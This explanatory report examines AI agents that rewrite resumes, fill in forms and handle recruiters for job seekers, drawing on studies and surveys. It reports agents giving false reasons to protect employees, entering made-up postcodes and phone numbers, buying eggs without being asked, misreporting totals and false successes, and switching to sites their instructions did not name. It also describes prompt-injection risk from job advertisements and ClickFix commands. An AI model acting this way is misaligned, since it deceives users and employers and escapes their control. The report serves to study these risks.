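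In Indukuri and Agrawal's test, the written rules alone reduced GPT-4.1-nano's detected fabrications to zero at the lowest temperature. Takano's guardrail left fabrications in half the drafts, but Takano counted more kinds of fabrication. Indukuri and Agrawal's detector for invented content checked only whether company names and job titles had changed. It would not have flagged the invented 90% improvement in the table above, or "Excel" in place of "basic Excel". It would also have missed most of the new claims with no basis in the resume, which made up 40 of the roughly 55 fabrications in Takano's guardrail drafts.

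Takano suggests that software should highlight each change and track qualifiers, because tired readers miss these. Highlighting changes is easy, but tracking qualifiers is harder, judging by *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), which describes a tool built to catch AI rewrites that keep a claim but drop the doubt attached to it. In one of Kwon's examples, an agent stores a rumor of someone's promotion as a dated fact. A word list found 94% of negations in text it had not been tuned on, but only 66% of hedges, because English has many more ways to express doubt than to deny something. When Kwon added forty phrases to catch one set of difficult examples, the share the list found in that set rose from 25% to 92%, but it found only 14% in a new set of similar examples. A language model asked whether a sentence contained a hedge found 79% of hedges in one sample, while the word list found 62% in the same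 sample.

Kwon tested news, scientific text and agents' notes, not resumes. The clerk's problem is easier in one respect, because the tool only has to cover the qualifiers in one person's resume. There may be ten or fifteen, such as "basic", "assisted with" and "part-time". The clerk can list them once and have the software check that each one is kept.

A second language model can also look for errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. A resume checker should do better on deletions, but only if the agent's designers give it the original resume to compare against. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter because a clerk who sees too many will start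 to ignore them.

### Tracing each line to a source

A stricter safeguard is to require a source for every line. The clerk's history is split into short records, such as one duty in one job. The agent must attach a supporting record to each line it writes, and software rejects any line without one. The clerk can then compare each new line with its record instead of trying to remember what the original resume contained.

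Abhinav's resume tool searches a person's older resumes for relevant experience. Only text that it retrieves from the applicant's records may appear under an employer's name. If the records contain too little, the model can write suggestions, but the tool keeps them in a separate list and out of the finished resume. In a small trial of 18 runs, the tool never invented a company, but Abhinav did not measure how accurately it traced its claims to their sources.

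A line can have a source in the applicant's records and still overstate it. For example, "basic Excel" could become "Excel", and "helped to prepare the payroll" could become "led the payroll". The old resumes may also contain exaggerations. Abhinav's tool saves some of the text it generates for reuse, so if an inflated line gets through review once, the tool might later retrieve it as part of the applicant's record.

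In the safest version, the clerk would approve a few dozen sentences about each past job, and the agent could only select and reorder them. It could still mislead by leaving things out, but it could not invent a qualification. The resume would match the advertisement's wording less closely, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a clerk who wants to send applications without reading each one.

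### Answers with no source

This approach works less well for the written answers, because an application may ask for things that no resume contains. Suppose the form asks why the clerk left the last job, and the agent knows from the clerk's email that the reason was a dispute with a manager. The agent can reveal the dispute, leave the answer blank or give some other reason. It could easily write "seeking new challenges," which would be hard to disprove.

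Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, tested agents in a similar conflict. In a simulated company, AI agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the employees had privately told colleagues that they wanted to avoid working with a third because of harassment. Their agents could read those messages and had been told not to reveal private information, but another agent kept asking for reasons. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. Of the 140 agents that ran on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim, then concluded that the claim was not false.

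Application forms usually involve less pressure than this experiment. Each question appears once, and the applicant can often leave it blank. The experiment also made it difficult to be honest, discreet and successful at the same time. Even so, it suggests that telling an agent to protect the clerk's privacy may not be enough. The strongest instruction cut disclosure from 71% to 1%, but an agent that withholds the real reason can still give a false one. The clerk can avoid this problem by writing the answers about motives and reasons for leaving, and letting the agent reuse them word for word.

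### Would applicants do better with their own history?

None of these experiments asked applicants to check resumes about themselves. Applicants should be much better than Takano at judging whether an addition is true, because they know their own work history. Takano's synthetic people had no history beyond the page, so every addition counted as a fabrication. If a model adds that a real payroll clerk reconciled accounts, the claim may well be true even though the clerk never listed it, and only the clerk can tell.

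Even reviewers who know the subject may not read carefully. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply, and Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal with the errors properly.

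This is partly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped a good deal, but the accuracy of the most experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

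Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot. But speech recognition errors often look like errors, such as a wrong word mid-sentence, while a false line in a resume usually makes sense.

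Unlike the physicians and radiologists, applicants also have a motive to leave false claims in, since the claims flatter them and may help them get the job. Manning reports a 2026 survey by the resume company Resume Genius in which 36% of applicants admitted listing skills that they did not yet have but intended to learn if hired. Such an applicant might notice that the agent has added Workday and leave it in. Better highlighting won't help, because the applicant has already seen the false claim, and the blame for it then shifts to the applicant.

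In a survey of 2,000 US adults for Novoresume's *New Study* (2026), 27.1% said they had submitted a fully AI-written resume without editing it. Of those who had let AI write most or all of their latest resume, 74.8% admitted to something inaccurate on a resume, compared with 24.6% of people who had used no AI. Novoresume sells resume software, and only about 150 respondents had used AI that heavily. People who care less about accuracy may also be more willing to let AI write their resumes, so the survey can't show that AI caused the difference.

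Applicants can come to believe the exaggerations in an AI-written resume. *当AI写的简历被问住时* (丁, 2026), a student's newspaper column about such resumes, describes a classmate whose resume credited her with leading the planning of a campus event, when in fact she had helped carry a table. The text was so convincing that she half believed it, and she sent it to twenty employers. At an interview, she had no answer when asked which part of the event she had been responsible for and how she had controlled the budget.

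Applicants will probably do better than Takano on dates, employers and qualifications, which they know without looking anything up. They may do worse on flattering descriptions of work they really did, because they remember it vaguely and welcome the stronger wording. Before sending the resume, the clerk can test each changed line with the interviewer's question of what exactly they did and how it turned out. If the clerk remembers only an afternoon of helping a colleague check timesheets, "led payroll for the company" should go back to the old wording.

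## Filling in the form and submitting it

Before the form is submitted, the clerk can still delete the agent's mistakes. Submitting it sends the application to an employer. After that, the application often can't be withdrawn, and sometimes the applicant can't apply again, so the clerk may be unable to correct a mistake found later.

A form also puts more pressure on the agent to guess than a resume does, because a resume can leave a subject out, but many forms won't go through until every required field has an answer. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks on live websites. One agent was collecting car insurance quotes from an American site for a fictional user in Toronto. When the site rejected the Canadian postcode, the agent entered 10001, a New York code, and continued through about forty screens to the quotes. The automated grader passed this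 run, as well as one in which the agent had made up a phone number. An agent could complete a job application in the same way, by entering a false answer to a question about work permits.

### Fields where a guess does harm

Most of a form is names, dates and addresses, which software can copy from a saved profile, though even these can go wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *FormFactory* that the resume readers built into job sites may record an internship as a full-time job. A few other fields need more care because the resume doesn't contain the answer or because the answer commits the applicant to something.

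American employers often ask whether applicants may work in the country now and whether they will ever need the employer to sponsor a visa. A foreign graduate on a student visa may have to answer yes to both, but an agent that sees an American degree and address could easily answer no to the second. The graduate might then pass the screening on a false answer and lose the offer once the employer learns about the visa. Answering yes for someone who needs no sponsorship can end the application immediately.

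The expected salary an agent enters can hurt the applicant even when it isn't false. If the clerk earns $48,000 and hopes for $56,000, an agent that enters the current salary has asked for $8,000 a year less than the clerk wants before any negotiation. If it enters a market average above the employer's limit, a rule may reject the clerk. Mistakes about start dates are easier to correct. If the agent writes "immediately" when the clerk has to work a month's notice, a short email usually fixes it.

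Employers ask about criminal records in different ways. One asks about all convictions, another about the past seven years, and a third excludes sealed records. Resumes don't list convictions, so an agent that guesses will likely answer "no", which may be false. A cautious "yes" may reveal something the applicant had no duty to mention. The agent needs the applicant's own answer to the exact question on each form.

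Questions on disability, ethnicity and sex are usually optional, and often include an answer such as "I do not wish to answer". A model could guess some of the answers from a name or a gap in employment, but even a correct guess takes away the applicant's choice about whether to tell the employer. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to leave an optional field blank or use a reasonable default when the user's files held no answer. Either works for a middle initial, but leaving the field blank is the only safe option for a disability question.

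Application forms often have a required consent box, which covers the use of personal data for this job, and an optional one, which might let the employer keep the data for years or send text messages. An agent whose goal is to complete the form has no reason to leave the optional box empty.

The law may also hold the applicant to the attestation. No one can answer it in advance, because whether it is true depends on what the agent has just typed.

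### How accurately agents fill in forms

In 2025, AI agents were very bad at filling in forms. Li and colleagues built 25 web forms, including job applications, and gave six models a document, such as a resume, to fill them in from. No model got above 5% accuracy. On whole forms, the best one scored about 1% for clicking in the right place and 73% for choosing the right value. The models had to specify each click by its pixel position, so they often chose the right value but couldn't click on the right box.

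*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with document-style forms. Models working alone generally filled in at most 3% of fields correctly. Claude Computer Use, an agent that controls a mouse and keyboard, reached 21.1%, and Claude 4 reached 23.0% with an added tool for locating fields. On loan applications with about 89 fields each, a misplaced answer could easily land in another field, leaving the intended field blank and making the other one wrong. An agent that reads a web page's underlying text doesn't have to find the boxes by eye, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's agents fill in forms.

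By 2026, getting through a real website had become as much of an obstacle for AI agents as knowing the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models 153 tasks on 144 sites and blocked the final request that would have placed an order or sent an application. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. The models did worst on job search. Of the six models with separate results for the eight job-search tasks, five completed none and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed one.

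These scores are a poor guide to how many wrong answers an employer would receive, because many agents never submitted an application. Indeed and ZipRecruiter both blocked agents as bots. The agents were easy to recognize because they typed a character every 3 to 16 milliseconds, compared with about 200 to 270 for people, and didn't move the mouse continuously as people do. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Sonnet, eight were blocked this way and seven stopped just before the final button, which leaves the clerk a few minutes of work.

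A false report of success is worse. Sonnet reported that a food order was correct, but the request it sent lacked a required part and could not have placed an order. A clerk applying for a payroll job who receives such a report may wait for a reply until the application deadline has passed.

Those models are already out of date. On WildClawBench, a different set of 60 agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 65%, according to the leaderboard from the research group InternLM. The two benchmarks aren't comparable, though, and job boards can still block bots that use better models.

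The best form-filling results of 2026 come from systems built for one kind of form. *CLAIRE* (2026) describes software for healthcare administration that relies on a schema, a machine-readable description of the form's fields. On synthetic forms, the full system filled in every field correctly every time. A simpler system that also used a schema got 94.1% of fields right but completed only 51.8% of forms, because it missed fields that appear only after an earlier answer. Job forms have such fields too, such as a visa-type box that appears after an applicant answers "yes" to needing sponsorship. Without its schema, CLAIRE completed only 20% of forms. A job-search agent must fill in forms from thousands of employers, mostly without a schema prepared for it, so it probably won't match CLAIRE's perfect score.

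*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports how accurately a company's software filled in forms from real clinical phone calls. Reviewers rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of fields and found at least one error in 0.58% and 0.44% of calls. These results are far better than any on job applications, but the company chose the forms and set up the software for them.

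### What one wrong field in a hundred adds up to

Suppose an agent gets each field right 99% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that it gets a 30-field form entirely right is then 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about 26 of every 100 applications would contain at least one error. To get 95% of these forms entirely right, the agent would need 99.83% accuracy per field, about what the clinical software achieved.

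In a job search, however, errors are seldom independent, because most answers come from one saved profile. At the opposite extreme, the agent copies the same 30 answers perfectly into every form, but each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong when the clerk set up the profile. Each application still has a 26% chance of containing an error, but now either all 45 of the clerk's applications contain one or none do. If the errors were independent, about 12 of the 45 would contain one.

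How much the clerk gains from checking a few applications depends on whether the errors share a cause. If the profile is wrong, every application contains the mistake, so the clerk can catch it by reading the first one carefully and correct the profile before sending the rest. If errors are independent, reading five applications has a 78% chance of turning up a mistake, but about ten of the other 40 will still contain one.

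Real errors fall somewhere in between. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, 60% of the calls with an error went wrong because of something outside the form-filling model, such as misheard speech or a faulty setup. The period with more wrong fields had fewer calls with an error, as one would expect if mistakes came in clusters. In job applications, a cluster would most likely start in the profile.

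A profile can also go out of date. If the clerk's work permit expires in June and nobody updates the profile, every application from July onward may contain a false answer, even if the clerk checked everything carefully in March.

### What AI companies' agents do before submitting

The large AI companies have rules about when their agents must stop and ask the user. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) described an early version of these rules for Operator, an agent with its own browser. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI also trained it to decline some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions "like making a decision on a job application".

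That wording fits an employer better than a candidate, since employers make decisions on applications and candidates fill them in. The same announcement lists filling out forms among Operator's abilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), on Operator's successor, also supports this reading. It describes a test of whether the agent refuses to make high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit from highly sensitive personal data. Landlords, employers and lenders make those decisions. But a Washington Post column carried by NZ Herald took the rule to mean that Operator should decline "filling out a job application", which would mean OpenAI had ruled out job applications by agents. More likely, Operator could fill in the form but had to ask before submitting it.

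The same column describes a case where Operator did not ask before buying something. The columnist told it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and logged it in to grocery services with saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. A few minutes later, the columnist got a phone alert for a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, or about $31 with the tip and fees. Nobody had asked it to buy anything, and it wrongly reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

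This could happen because the model had to recognize when to ask for confirmation, and training made that likely but not certain. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that on 607 test tasks, Operator asked 92% of the times it should have. At that rate, an agent sending the clerk's 45 applications would submit about four without asking.

Confirmations were still useful. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%. Operator's successor asked for confirmation 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes communications. OpenAI doesn't say whether these include job applications, but they could well do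 so.

OpenAI has since withdrawn both agents, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the current rules for its browser. In July 2026, OpenAI was telling users to keep to public sites that needed no login or payment, but the browser can now work on sites where the user has signed in. OpenAI designed it to ask the user before taking actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Permission to visit a site doesn't count as approval for such an action. Job applications aren't among OpenAI's examples, but they seem to fit the description.

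Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before submitting web forms. Gemini may also hand the browser back for the user to accept terms of service or create an account. The user reviews a plan at the start, but Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with them.

Anthropic leaves more to the user. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude generally asks before each action, though in one version of the product it works within a plan the user has approved. In Auto mode, the default in the other version, Claude checks each action for safety and asks only when needed. In Skip mode, nothing checks its actions automatically. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information, and it may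 not create accounts. The guide doesn't list submitting a form among the actions that always need permission or those that are prohibited, so in Auto mode Claude might submit an application without asking the user first. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely or consider Manual mode for work with real consequences, including messages sent in their name.

Many employers require an account before they show the form. With Claude or Gemini, the clerk may therefore have to be present at the start, whether or not they are needed at the end.

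These rules apply to the companies' own products, so a firm that builds a job-search agent on one of their models has to design its own checkpoints. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for such developers, tells them to get the user's confirmation immediately before "submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party". An agent that submits applications under standing instructions skips that confirmation. The guide also tells developers that an agent should never guess sensitive data, which includes contact details and medical or legal information, and that typing such data into a form counts as sending it. Treating typing as sending is sensible for job forms, because a site may save what the agent has typed before anyone presses Submit.

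Google's *Computer use* describes a similar tool for developers, a safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. A copy of Google's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) also advises against using the feature for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where serious errors can't be corrected, all of which a job application can involve.

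Some developers leave submission to the applicant. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that suggests answers with citations but does not submit them, because of the risks of misrepresentation, breaking an institution's rules and accidental disclosure. These risks also apply to job applications, and the citations would help the clerk check an answer against its source.

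### When the agent keeps going

An agent can also do harm by sending an accurate application twice. The same payroll job may appear on two job boards and on the employer's own site, and an agent that tracks only links will treat it as three jobs. A page that freezes after the agent presses Submit can also lead to a duplicate, because the agent can't tell from the screen whether the employer has the application. It should look for a confirmation email or an entry in the site's list of applications before it tries again. In its current guide, OpenAI likewise tells developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the model's final answer.

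An agent that is blocked on one site may switch to another. When Zillow blocked one of the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues, the agent moved to another rental site, although its instructions named Zillow. In another task, the recruitment firm LHH took the place of the job site Hired. For the clerk, a switch like this could result in a duplicate application, or in one sent through an agency to an employer the clerk had excluded. A list of excluded employers protects the clerk only if the agent checks it just before submitting and stops when it can't tell who the employer is.

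A malicious advertiser could also put instructions for the agent in a job advertisement, such as an order to send the applicant's documents to another address. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios of this general kind, all of which had fooled earlier versions at some point, and found it susceptible 23% of the time, down from 62% without safeguards. A job-search agent is more exposed than one that books restaurants, because it reads hundreds of pages written by strangers while holding the clerk's home address and work history.

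Some agents get stuck and repeat themselves. One agent in tests by Zhang and colleagues took 1,204 actions on Airbnb before the 30-minute limit, and another agent sent variations of the same invalid command for more than 100 turns. Neither loop achieved anything, but a loop with a working Submit button could reach many employers. OpenAI advises developers to limit steps, time or cost and to let users cancel. For job applications, a daily limit on submissions would be more useful, because an agent can send many applications quickly and cheaply.

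An agent can also cause problems when it works exactly as instructed. Suppose the clerk accepts an offer on Friday evening and forgets about the agent, which is still following instructions from March. OpenAI's cloud browser can continue a task after the user has closed the computer. At the rate in Loopcv's illustration, 1,247 applications a week, the agent would send about 445 more by Monday morning. Some of those employers would spend time on a candidate who is no longer looking.

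Smaller changes of mind cause the same problem, such as when the clerk decides against moving to another city or hears from a friend that a company treats its staff badly. Changing the search settings may not affect applications already in the queue. The clerk can check by pausing the agent while a few applications are waiting and seeing whether any still go out. It also helps if standing instructions expire after a week unless the clerk renews them, since a clerk who forgets loses only a few days of applications.

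## Answering recruiters and attending interviews

When employers reply to applications, an agent could sort their messages, arrange a time to talk, answer questions about pay or reasons for leaving a job, and even supply the applicant's words in the interview. The applicant can refile a misplaced message or move a meeting, but once a recruiter has read the agent's answer about salary, the applicant can't correct it without contradicting the earlier answer.

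### Sorting messages and arranging a time

Most of the messages will be thank-you emails, rejections and job alerts, which an agent can safely put aside, but it might put aside an interview invitation too. In *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026), Daniel Chait, the chief executive of Greenhouse, says that only five in 100 applications reach an interview. At that rate, the clerk's 45 applications would lead to about two interviews, and the clerk could miss half of them if the agent filed one invitation among the job alerts. The agent should never delete anything, so that the clerk can still find a misfiled invitation in time.

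Some services, such as CareerBoom, receive replies in a separate mailbox. The clerk then doesn't have to let an agent read years of personal email, but does have to remember to check the new mailbox. Kitson reports that even shortlisted candidates wait an average of 19 days for a first interview, and by then a clerk who has heard nothing may have stopped checking or cancelled the subscription. CareerBoom doesn't say in its announcement whether it forwards copies to users, or whether they can still read the mailbox after they leave. A clerk who loses access could miss an invitation or a change of time, and the employer would probably assume that the clerk had lost interest. The clerk could also lose the only record of what the agent told each employer. If the service allows forwarding, it is worth turning on and testing with one message.

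An agent that can see the clerk's calendar can usually arrange an interview time without help. If it books an interview during the monthly payroll run, the clerk can ask to move it, and most recruiters will agree once. Turning down a time is riskier, because a recruiter who offers only Tuesday and is told the clerk is busy may treat this as a withdrawal and call the next person. The agent should also include in the calendar entry the advertisement and the exact resume it sent, because a clerk who never read the application won't otherwise know what the interviewer has read.

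### Questions about pay, reasons and availability

Suppose a recruiter asks whether a clerk would accept $50,000. The clerk hopes for $56,000, but an agent trying to keep the application under consideration may well say yes. The clerk can still turn down an offer at $50,000, but the recruiter has planned around that figure and may feel misled when the clerk asks for more. A wrong start date given to a recruiter is as easy to correct as one on a form.

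Reasons for leaving are harder to handle by email than on a form, because a recruiter can ask follow-ups. If the agent writes "seeking new challenges" to hide a dispute with a manager, the recruiter may ask what challenges the old job lacked, and the agent has to invent those too. The clerk then has to stick to this story in the interview, though they may never have read it.

Letting the agent send these replies itself wouldn't save much time anyway. If 45 applications lead to two interviews, the clerk may have only a handful of these emails to answer, and the agent can draft the replies. When the clerk is at work, the agent can tell the recruiter to expect an answer the next day, which commits the clerk to almost nothing.

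Ashutosh Garg, the chief executive of the hiring software company Eightfold AI, wants applicants to let software answer such questions openly. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes Garg's TwinCafe, where job seekers upload a resume, work samples and other documents to create a digital version of themselves. A recruiter could question this "twin" about past jobs before meeting the person, or have another agent question it. This is much more honest than an agent writing emails under the clerk's name, because the recruiter knows that software is answering.

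Garg also expects recruiters to use the twin for some of their fact-checking. That seems doubtful, because a twin that draws on the applicant's resume will tend to repeat the resume's errors. Garg says a twin can "fill in the blanks" about things like career breaks. If the documents don't explain a break, the twin's answer should make that clear, but Stoller reports no test of whether it does.

### How a false claim comes back as a question

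Takano, who measured how often models fabricate when they rewrite resumes, points out that hiring tools often work in stages. One stage rewrites the resume, the next generates practice interview questions from it, and another gives feedback on the answers. Each stage treats the previous one's output as fact.

Suppose the agent has changed "helped to prepare one department's payroll" on a clerk's resume to "led payroll for the company". The practice tool asks how the clerk led the team through a failed payroll run, and its feedback suggests sounding more decisive. By the day of the interview, the clerk has rehearsed a story about something that never happened. Then the interviewer asks how many people were on the team and who approved the final run. The clerk can either tell the truth, which reveals that the resume is wrong and may make the interviewer doubt the rest of it, or lie to cover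 an error the software introduced.

Takano has not yet reported results for the question stage, so nobody knows how many false claims reach it. Human review may be no more reliable there, since Takano approved one set of questions without editing it and skipped another.

Practice questions are more useful before the application goes out, while the clerk can still correct the resume. After that, the clerk can point out the error at the start of the interview, before the interviewer asks questions based on it.

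### Preparation, live prompting and stand-ins

Employers hold interviews to find out how a candidate thinks, explains things and copes with unexpected questions. They can still largely judge this when the candidate has prepared with AI. A clerk who practises with a model for a week may sound more fluent than usual, as they would after practising with a friend, but they still have to understand the questions and answer them unaided.

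With live prompting, software listens to the interviewer and displays an answer for the candidate to read out, so the employer mainly learns how good the software is. Candidates who expect to have the same software at work have a fair argument for being allowed to use it openly in some interviews, but using it secretly misleads an employer who wants to know what they can do alone.

A stand-in is another person, or a synthetic face and voice, that attends the interview as the candidate. The employer then learns nothing about the person who will do the job.

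Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) advises applicants to check each employer's rules, because some prohibit live AI tools in interviews or assessments. It quotes Chris Morrow, who runs the Manchester recruitment agency Digitalent, as saying that when the agency detects live prompting, "we tend to end the interview. It's cheating." An applicant who can't find a rule can ask, and should assume that live prompting is prohibited until the employer says otherwise.

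The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) is a membership body for companies that recruit graduates. Tech Times UK reports that 66% of respondents to the ISE's 2026 survey had at least one graduate misuse AI in an interview (ISE, 2026). The share that suspected or confirmed any misconduct during recruitment rose from 78% to 85% to 92% over three years.

These figures count employers, not graduates, so they may make misuse of AI seem more common than it is. If one graduate in 100 misused AI and employers noticed every case, an employer that interviewed 100 graduates would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The true share of graduates who misuse AI could be higher, because employers miss some cases, or lower, because they sometimes wrongly suspect graduates.

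Enhancv, which sells a resume builder, surveyed 1,066 US job seekers in April 2026, and nearly half said they used their own AI to handle one-way interviews run by an employer's AI. But "handle" could mean anything from practising beforehand to reading out generated answers.

### Impostors

In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes hiring an engineer for The Markup and CalMatters, two American news organisations. More than 400 applications arrived within 12 hours. One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website and its Blacklight tool. When Losowsky asked about their experience, several others said they couldn't discuss it because of non-disclosure agreements.

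One applicant looked more promising. Losowsky knew someone at a company on the resume, who confirmed the company had hired the applicant and recommended him highly. In the video interview, the man gave vague answers and said it felt freezing that day in Morrisville, North Carolina, where he claimed to live, though it was 82 degrees Fahrenheit there. Losowsky later sent a screenshot to the contact, who said this was not the person the company had hired.

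The impostor had apparently borrowed a real person's work history, so an ordinary reference check made the application look better. A picture of the interviewee was needed to expose him. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea's Fraudulent IT Schemes* quotes similar advice from the FBI, which recommends saving images from an interview to compare them with whoever appears in later meetings, because one person may pass the interview and another do the work.

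Some impostors belong to organised schemes. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments warn that North Korean workers who seek remote jobs under false identities increasingly use other people to attend interviews, and even to meet employers in person. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that helpers may coach the worker for the interview. *Candidate Fraud Isn't a Screening Problem* (Staney, 2026) points out that deepfake detection software can't catch a paid helper, because the helper's face and documents are real.

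Surveys give very different estimates of how many employers have encountered impostors or live prompting. The figures below come from HR Dive, Staney and iprospectcheck's *Know Before You Hire*.

| Who ran the survey | What it sells | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse (2025) | Hiring software | US hiring managers | 32% had caught or suspected AI scripts in interviews, and 18% had dealt with deepfakes |
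| Checkr (2026) | Background and identity checks | 3,000 hiring managers | 40% had interviewed someone using a fake identity |
| iprospectcheck | Background checks | 1,500 US managers and company owners | 22.9% may have unknowingly interviewed a stand-in or deepfake |

All three companies sell products that employers might buy because of such fears. Their surveys also asked different questions, and a manager who says they "may have" met an impostor is only guessing. None of the results measures the share of candidates who are impostors. For example, a manager who has interviewed 200 people and met one impostor would be counted in Checkr's 40%.

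### Real candidates taken for AI

Employers who expect fakes will also reject real people. Kitson reports that in Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 89% of the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Employers can't be sure about people they never met, and the figure doesn't measure how many applicants were wrongly rejected. Greenhouse also has an interest in the result, because it promotes voice AI interviews as the solution. Still, the share of employers who think they have made this mistake is striking.

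A job-search agent can make an honest applicant look like a fake one. Losowsky grew suspicious when many resumes shared the same design and bolded similar phrases, and when answers about why people wanted the job followed nearly the same four-sentence pattern. Thousands of people using the same agent could easily produce these similarities. Another warning sign was an oddly formatted email address, which an applicant might have if a service created the mailbox. Some LinkedIn profiles also listed different employers from the resume, which could happen if an agent rewrote the resume without updating LinkedIn. The clerk can reduce the risk by using one ordinary email address and personally writing the answer about why they want the job.

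Interviewers can also suspect honest candidates. Morrow listens for delays, filler phrases such as "That's a good question", and very formal language. Tech Times UK cautions that these signs prove nothing, since people pause and speak formally for other reasons. Nervous candidates and those speaking a second language probably do so more often.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates use live prompting. An interviewer who recognises 80% of them and wrongly suspects 10% of the other 950 will suspect 40 people who used it and 95 who didn't. If the interviewer ends every suspicious interview, about 70% of those sent away will be honest. A better response is to ask for more detail about something the candidate has just said, or to offer a meeting in person. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in Greenhouse's full survey of 1,347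 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries had added another human interview. An extra interview slows hiring, but it gives real candidates another chance to show they are real.

### False recruiters

Scammers also impersonate employers. They copied Losowsky's job advertisement, set up an email address that resembled The Markup's, and sent job seekers technical tests carrying its logo. People who completed the tests received a contract signed by a supposed chief executive. The scammers waited until then to ask for financial information, which they said they needed to pay the new employee.

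An agent could easily have gone along with every step of this scam. The scammers linked to the genuine advertisement, so checking that the job existed would have made the fraud more convincing. Each request also resembled one that real employers make. To catch the scam, the agent would have had to compare the sender's address with the one on The Markup's website, or the applicant would have had to contact The Markup directly.

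Other scams begin with a recruiter. *The Phantom Recruiter* describes the two-year job search of Kimberly Pepper-Hoctor, a communications executive. She met fake recruiters who obtained sensitive data from candidates and then disappeared. Several recruiters who falsely claimed to represent Amazon gave her conflicting information. An agent that handles each email separately could miss a conflict that a person might notice, and reply to every email.

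When an agent has sent hundreds of applications, a fake recruiter is more believable because the applicant can no longer tell from memory whether a message is a reply. The agent should therefore check each message against the applications it sent. This won't catch a scammer who posted the original advertisement, because the agent did apply to them.

Employers' fear of impostors also helps scammers. In the FBI's 2026 alert, the governments urge online hiring platforms to examine identity documents strictly, and 80.9% of iprospectcheck's respondents wanted identity verification to be standard in background screening. As these checks become normal, a request for a passport scan will look less suspicious, and an agent that holds the scan may send it within seconds. A leaked scan is harder to remedy than a leaked bank password, which the clerk can change, because the clerk can't make a scammer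 delete the scan.

A fake recruiter may also want access to the applicant's computer. KnowBe4's *North Korean Hackers Target Job Seekers With Phony Interviews* (2026) reports research by the security company Recorded Future on a North Korean group that approaches software developers about jobs. The group uses ClickFix attacks, which trick people into running harmful commands on their own machines. An agent that can run commands might run these on its own if it mistook them for part of a skills test.

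For these reasons, an agent that replies without human review should have no access to identity documents, bank details or a means of payment, and shouldn't run anything a recruiter sends. A genuine employer may need the clerk's documents and bank details to start paying a salary, but by then the clerk will have time to look up the company's telephone number independently and call to check.

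## What mass applications do to other applicants and to employers

Each application the payroll clerk's agent sends takes up a recruiter's time, and if the recruiter runs out of time, someone else's application goes unread. This is congestion, which means employers receive more applications than they can read carefully.

Agents also make it easy to write a letter that seems meant for one employer. Such a letter used to be a signal, which means employers could use it to judge ability or interest because weaker or less interested applicants found it harder to write. Employers learn less from it once software can write one for anybody. The two harms can occur separately. A job site that limits how many applications people send may avoid much of the congestion, while employers still lose the signal.

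### When everyone applies twice as often

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and ten employers are hiring. Each person applies to five employers, the applications spread evenly, and each employer has time to read 50. The employers can then read all 500 applications, including all five from each person.

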